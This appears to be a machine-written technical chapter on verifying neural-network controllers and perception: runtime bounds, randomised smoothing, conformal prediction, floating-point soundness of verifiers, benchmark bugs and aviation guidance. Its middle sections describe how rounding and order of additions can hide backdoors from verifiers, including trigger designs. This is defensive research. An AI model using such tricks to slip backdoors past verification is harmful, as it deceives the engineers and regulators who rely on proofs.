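A robot can compute certified bounds while it runs and use them to choose its actions, as an alternative to proving a fixed controller safe. Everett, Lütjens and How developed this approach in CARRL, short for certified adversarial robustness for deep reinforcement learning. CARRL uses a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available action in a given state.

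An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest estimate in the observed state. CARRL instead computes a certified lower bound on each action's estimate over all states within distance ε of the observed one, and picks the action with the highest bound. The calculation uses linear bounds like those of Fast-Lin and CROWN and is fast enough to repeat at every step.

Suppose a robot observes a pedestrian 5 metres away, with a possible error of 1 metre. Its Q-network assigns a value of 2(d − 4) to passing, where d is the distance in metres, and 1 to waiting. At the observed distance, passing has a value of 2, which is higher than waiting. But the true distance could be as little as 4 metres, where passing has a value of 0, so CARRL chooses to wait.

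This is a sound way to handle uncertain observations, but it does not prove that the robot's trajectory is safe. The bound applies to the Q-network's output, a learned prediction of future reward that may be wrong. The prediction also normally assumes that the agent will see the state correctly from the next step onwards. And the action with the highest lower bound may still be bad if the others are worse.

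The plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) illustrates the last problem. If the available commands are −0.4, 0 and 0.4 and the state is 0.9, the best choice is −0.4, and CARRL would pick it with a good Q-network. The next state is 0.95, where −0.4 is still the best choice, but it takes the state to 1.025, which is unsafe. A safety proof needs an invariant set or a reachable-set calculation that includes the plant, and CARRL has neither.

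### Randomised smoothing

Deterministic verifiers often cannot handle large perception networks. Statistical methods can handle them because they only need to run the network many times. Estornell and colleagues note that such methods typically give guarantees that hold with higher probability as computing time increases.

Randomised smoothing certifies classifiers of almost any size. It builds a new, smoothed classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the image and returns whichever class the original network would choose most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within the l2 radius

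R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

Nobody can compute the probability p exactly, so the method estimates it from random samples. A typical choice is 100,000 noisy copies of the image and a confidence level of 99.9 percent, so the bound is invalid in at most one of every 1,000 runs on average. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. More noise increases this limit but also hides details that the classifier needs.

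The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still misclassify the unaltered image or a tiny perturbation of it. A robot that relies on the certificate must use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times per image and takes a majority vote. Each vote has a small chance of error.

For a network that estimates a position, Chiang and colleagues proposed using the median of its outputs on copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the image changes by at most σ in l2 distance, this median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original. If the true position is known, this range bounds the perception error, but again only for images within l2 distance σ of that one original.

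The chances of error also add up over a run. If a controller relies on 500 certificates that each have a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 50 percent. Lowering the chance for each certificate to 0.001 percent reduces the total to at most 0.5 percent, but requires more samples or slightly smaller radii.

### Conformal error bounds and feedback

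Conformal prediction uses measured errors to bound the next one. Suppose we measure the network's error on 99 images with known states and sort the errors. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the order, ignoring ties. So with at least 95 percent probability, the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors. If that 95th smallest error is 0.4, the new estimate is within the budget of 0.5 with at least the same probability.

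The argument works for any network and any distribution of images. It needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 images and the new one is equally likely. The 95 percent is an average over all images from the source, so the bound could fail on every image with low sun if such images are rare enough.

Feedback undermines exchangeability because the network's errors influence which images come next. Suppose the calibration images come from a careful human driver who keeps |x| below 0.6, and 95 percent of the errors are at most 0.3 in magnitude. In the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − e, errors of this size never take the car beyond 0.6. But a rare larger error, say −0.5 at x = 0.6, takes it to 0.8. The human driver never went there, so the view is unfamiliar and the network's errors may be as large as 0.9 in magnitude. An error of −0.9 can then take the car to 1.3.

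Calibrating on complete runs avoids this problem. The engineer runs the actual network and controller 99 times from randomly drawn starts, records the largest error in each run, and again takes the 95th smallest. In a new run drawn in the same way, all errors stay within this bound with at least 95 percent probability, however strongly they depend on one another. If the engineer then uses the bound to adjust the controller, the problem returns because the new controller will visit different states, and the engineer needs to calibrate again on a fresh set of runs.

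Heng Yang and Pavone applied conformal prediction to keypoints in 2023. Their method finds a region around each keypoint so that, with a chosen probability, all the regions contain their true points. It then calculates which poses are compatible with those regions. Unlike the certificates of Luo and colleagues, this guarantee covers real variation between images, but only if new images come from the same source as the calibration set.

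### Semi-probabilistic guarantees

Ma and colleagues combine sampling with worst-case proofs. They draw N starting states at random and compute for each one a reachable set that covers every image their generator can produce over the next K steps. If the verifier proves V of these starts safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starts that are safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

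The result is probabilistic over the vehicle's starting state and worst-case over the camera images from that state. This division is sensible because engineers can often sample realistic starting states but can hardly list all lighting conditions and road surfaces with their probabilities. It also makes verification easier, since each calculation starts from a single state instead of a large box of states.

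Ma and colleagues use 2,000 starting states. At 99 percent confidence, the square root is 0.036, so 1,900 proofs would certify 91.4 percent of starting states, and all 2,000 would certify only 96.4 percent. The inequality behind the formula is loose when all 2,000 proofs succeed. An exact binomial calculation for that case gives 99.8 percent at the same confidence.

They also train the controller to make this kind of proof easier. Training starts from a controller that imitates a conventional one, and the loss penalises deviations from its commands and wide certified bounds on the vehicle's distance from the lane centre. The algorithm revisits hard-to-verify starting states more often and gradually lengthens the horizon K. As with the miniature racing car, the controllers for simulated aircraft taxiing and lane following had higher certified probabilities than those from three rival methods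 and performed about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

The guarantee covers only K steps and still depends on the unmeasured gap between generated and real images. The sampled initial states must also be independent of training, because a controller may be easier to verify on states it was trained on.

### Using both kinds of guarantee in a safety argument

A worst-case guarantee covers rare events and deliberate attacks without any estimate of how likely they are. It also doesn't weaken over time. If the perception error is below 0.5 in every state, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant, so a system that starts there stays there for any number of steps. But the guarantee requires the error bound to hold without exception. If fog pushes the error past the bound, we can't tell from the proof how dangerous the situation is.

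Statistical guarantees can use real images and cover perception systems that no verifier can analyse, but demonstrating high reliability takes many samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most one run in a million fails, an engineer needs about three million independent runs without a failure. Aviation authorities typically require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours to demonstrate this way.

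The modular approach lets engineers combine a statistical guarantee for perception with a proof for the controller. If perception errors stay below 0.4 throughout a run with 99 percent probability, and the proof covers all errors up to 0.5, the run is safe with at least 99 percent probability. The proof adds no uncertainty, so more and better perception data directly improve the overall figure. For the remaining 1 percent, the vehicle needs another safeguard, such as a second sensor or a monitor that stops it.

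The 99 percent figure must also hold after deployment, when the weather, camera or road may differ from those in the calibration runs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception errors from sample runs and derives a safety probability from it. It then adds a validation step to check the result for the environment where the system is deployed.

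## When a proof fails for the deployed network

A verifier normally proves a property of an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The network deployed in an aircraft or robot calculates with rounded numbers, so a correct proof about the idealised network may not hold for it. The verifier is also a program with its own rounding errors and bugs, so its proof may be wrong even if its method is sound in theory.

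### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format, the same happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

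Every neuron adds up many products, and the order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. A graphics processor divides a sum among many units, and the order can change from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) also attributes such variation to scheduling and to kernel fusion, which merges several operations into one.

The resulting differences are usually tiny and affect a certificate only if y comes very close to 0, which happens when the certified radius is almost as large as the robust radius. In the two-neuron network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x), whose robust radius is 1, an exact verifier can correctly certify the radius 0.999999999. At x = 0.999999999, y is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A controller that stores its input in single precision rounds this x to 1, where y is 0 and the property fails.

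In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point errors. For an already trained network, they found inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

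In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's arithmetic by building a network that causes numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. These errors can hide a backdoor, a feature that changes the network's behaviour when a trigger is present. When Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on this network, MIPVerify (the tool of Tjeng and colleagues) and two other tools that rely on optimisation gave wrong results. Tools that only propagate bounds, such as DeepPoly, did not.

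### A correct proof about the wrong calculation

Careful verifiers control their own rounding errors by outward rounding, which means rounding the lower end of a range down and the upper end up whenever that end isn't a floating-point number. The range then always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. They prove that it is not necessarily practically sound, which would require it to cover every output the deployed network can produce.

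They use sums such as

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³,

with 512 ones. The exact value is 512, and a computer that adds from left to right in double precision gets 512 too. Interval arithmetic in the same order gives the range from 512 to 512. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ loses every 1 to rounding and ends up with 0. The verifier's range is correct for the exact sum and wrong for that computer. If the verifier also starts with 2⁵³, outward rounding gives a range from 0 to 1,024, which contains both results.

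A neuron that computes this sum can detect the order of additions and trigger a backdoor. Szász and colleagues added such detectors to a classifier of handwritten digits. The modified network classifies 98.11 percent of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive, but only 0.11 percent when it is active, because the backdoor is designed to cause wrong answers. On the same graphics processor and software, one version had an accuracy of 0.11 percent when it received one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it received ten at a time.

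They tried three detectors that respond to the order of additions in eight deployments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. Another detector responds to a change of precision. They then tested whether ten verifier set-ups wrongly certified images for each network.

| Trigger | Deployments in which it activated | Set-ups it fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision that differs from the verifier's | 1 of 2 precisions | 10 of 10 |
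| Order of additions, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest (the sum above) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight deployments, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover it, because it is very hard to know every order of operations that a complex system might use. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like 2⁵³, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates proofs about normal networks. The experiment is most relevant to engineers who receive a network from someone they do not fully trust.

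Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, since it would still verify the idealised network. The verifier also cannot simply pick the worst order of addition. Szász and colleagues prove that two obvious candidates, adding the numbers from largest to smallest or by decreasing magnitude, do not always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

### SoundnessBench: violations hidden from attacks

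A bug in a verifier is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers. No other tool could find a violation, because the benchmark's filter had already removed those that were easy to find. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

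In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks with known violations that attacks are unlikely to find. They choose a random input near the edge of each perturbation ball and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to withstand attacks everywhere else in the ball. Because these aims conflict, each training step uses the attacks from the last 300 rounds so that the network doesn't forget how to withstand them. Finally, they discard every planted violation found by a much stronger attack that uses 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

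This left 206 hidden violations in 26 small networks. On the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the violations lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5, so an attack has to find a very small region. The collection also contains questions without a planted violation, so developers cannot assume that "proved" is always the wrong answer.

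Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three well-known tools:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten questions with hidden violations on two networks with average pooling when they split neurons, and some of them when they split inputs.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 such questions about vision transformers and all ten about a network that uses tanh, another smooth activation function.

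An average-pooling layer moves a small window across an image in steps of a fixed size, called the stride, and outputs the mean at each position. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used a library named auto_LiRPA, which always treated the stride as equal to the window's width. When the two differed, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how Marabou interacts with the optimizer Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

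The pooling error also shows that agreement between verifiers is limited evidence that a proof is correct. Two verifiers with different search methods gave the same false answer because they shared the code that computes the bounds, so comparing their results would have supported the false proof.

The tools returned no false results for most of the networks, including all the ordinary fully connected ones. This is encouraging, but the networks have at most 75 input values, and a tool that passes the test can still have bugs in operations the test doesn't use.

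### Wrong verdicts in the competitions

In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on the hardware used to find them but not on the hardware used to check them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property exactly when the organisers replay it. In the other, it can miss by up to 10⁻⁶. The table gives each tool's number of incorrect results in the regular track. These include reported violations for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample, so an incorrect result is not necessarily a false proof.

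| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox runs the network on well-spread sample inputs and refines the most extreme results by local search, so it does not compute sound bounds. If it finds no violation, it may report "proved", but its developer describes this result as "high-confidence but unsound".

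The increases in the right-hand column all come from overturned proofs. Each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its number of incorrect results rose (12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, for example). Those proofs may still be correct. Suppose the true minimum of y is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Then y stays above 0, and a proof of that property is correct. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input at the minimum counts as a violation, and the tool with the correct proof loses points.

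The organisers changed the rule in 2026. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted input set, and only one that also violates the property exactly can overturn another tool's proof. If the counterexample's output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but other tools keep their points too. The organisers calculate all outputs with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor so that the verdict is reproducible, but they acknowledge that a borderline case could turn out differently on another system.

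Under the new rule, the organisers recorded 1 incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 2 for SobolBox, 10 for ACT, 14 for SuperSimple, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. It received credit for 254 proofs but no violations, so many of its errors may be violations it reported without a valid counterexample. The other five tools had no incorrect results. These counts can't be compared with those from 2025 because the questions, tools and rules all changed.

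### Matching the arithmetic or leaving a margin

Outward rounding requires some extra calculation and makes the bounds slightly looser. It protects against the verifier's rounding errors, but it covers the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound under these conditions for the sums they study.

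The engineer has to make the deployed network deterministic first, which means fixing the processor, library and batch size. Any later change to the order of additions would require a new proof. According to *TAO*, systems that eliminate this variation, for example with libraries of reproducible operations, are considerably slower and take considerably more engineering work.

A safety margin avoids the need to know the order. Instead of proving that y is above 0, the verifier proves that it is above some m at least as large as the deployed network's possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, standard error analysis limits the rounding error, in any order, to about

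n·u·(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the sum with 512 ones, the limit is about 1,000, or twice the exact result. A verifier that included this error could not rule out an output of 0, so it could not miss the backdoor.

When a neuron adds 1,000 products of magnitude 0.1 or less in single precision, the limit on its rounding error is about 0.006. Actual errors are typically much smaller, but a worst-case proof has to allow for the full 0.006, and later layers can amplify it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input.

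The margin reduces the certified radius. In the two-neuron network, requiring y to be at least 0.01 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 1 to 0.98. Such a loss would hardly matter for a controller with plenty of room for error but could prevent a proof for one that operates close to its limits.

Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of one fixed step. Additions are then exact as long as no number exceeds the permitted range, so their order does not affect the result. However, the resulting network is coarser and may be less accurate, and the verifier has to analyse it instead of the original.

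### Proofs that a small program can check

None of these measures protects against a programming error like the one in auto_LiRPA. Modern verifiers are too large and heavily optimised to be verified themselves, so some can output a proof that a much simpler program checks.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for Marabou. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem. For each final case, it lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

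In the two-neuron network at radius 0.9, a violation would need y ≤ 0. The proof splits on the second neuron:

- If the neuron is off, y = 0.5 − x, so a violation requires 0.5 − x ≤ 0. The off condition is x ≤ 0. Adding the two gives 0.5 ≤ 0, a contradiction.
- If the neuron is on, y = 0.5 − 0.5x, so a violation requires 0.5 − 0.5x ≤ 0. The ball requires x ≤ 0.9. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives 0.5 ≤ 0.45, also a contradiction.

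The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers, 1 and 1 for the off case and 1 and ½ for the on case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and its arithmetic is more stable because it never divides. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at the affected case and the checker warns the user.

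The main drawback of proofs is their size. A single input is enough to show a violation, but a proof that the property holds may need a separate contradiction for each of an exponential number of cases. If every true property had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which is an open question but is not expected to be true. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduces proof size by removing facts that the verifier learned during its search but did not need for the result. The paper's best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while verification took 7 to 20 percent longer.

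*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes replacing the network with a simpler one that over-approximates it. One part of the proof justifies the replacement, and the other proves the property for the simpler network. Any fast verifier can first test whether the simpler network has the property, so the method attempts the slower proof only when it is likely to succeed. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also work on NeuralSAT, have published another method for generating and checking proofs.

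The checker now has to be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker was part of the same C++ program as the verifier and used floating-point numbers, which raised doubts about its results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Using Imandra let the developers formally prove the checker correct, along with the version of the Farkas lemma it relies on.

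This reliability makes the checker slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose between faster data structures and slower, verified ones. Users could also accept some parts of a proof unchecked, which saves time but reintroduces some of the trust that the checker was meant to replace.

A checked proof covers only the constraints given to the checker. If the program that translates the network into constraints encodes a pooling layer incorrectly, the checker can confirm a valid proof about the wrong network. The checker must therefore translate the network independently or use a verified translator. The constraints also normally describe real arithmetic, so a valid proof could exist for a network with the 512-ones backdoor. A complete argument therefore requires both a checked proof and a bound on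 the deployed network's rounding errors.

The competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs for their "proved" answers. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both describe such a requirement as a long-term goal.

### Formal evidence in aviation

Aviation already has rules for formal evidence about ordinary software. Under DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, applicants are expected to justify that their analysis method is sound and to state and justify its assumptions. For a neural network, these assumptions would include the precision and order of its calculations.

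In April 2023, EASA (the European Union's aviation safety agency) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for machine learning. The report places these methods within "learning assurance", the part of EASA's framework that covers how developers train a model and show that it behaves as required. Formal methods mainly serve the objectives on the stability of the training algorithm and the trained model. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes them as "anticipated means of compliance" for several key objectives, so they are a possible way to satisfy the regulator, not a requirement for every network.

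The report's example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor data. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property from the related competition benchmark:

- robustness, which limits how much the estimate changes when between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent
- monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the right direction when an input shifts by 5 to 20 percent
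- conditional properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around selected data points. They are also open-loop, and a maintenance estimate does not steer the aircraft, so the example does not show how to certify a controller. Collins Aerospace considers such checks important for showing that a network has no unintended functions, a concern the hidden backdoors also raise.

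EASA continued this work in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning applications. Its final report covers robustness. It also covers whether the data represent real operating conditions and whether the network generalises to new data, neither of which a robustness proof can establish. ACAS Xu was one of the project's three test cases. EASA's Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, a later draft of its guidance, extends the framework to reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers.

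In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports a three-month public consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. The agency expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. An applicant who uses a robustness proof as part of a safety case would still need to show that the verifier is reliable and that the proof applies to the network running on the aircraft's hardware.
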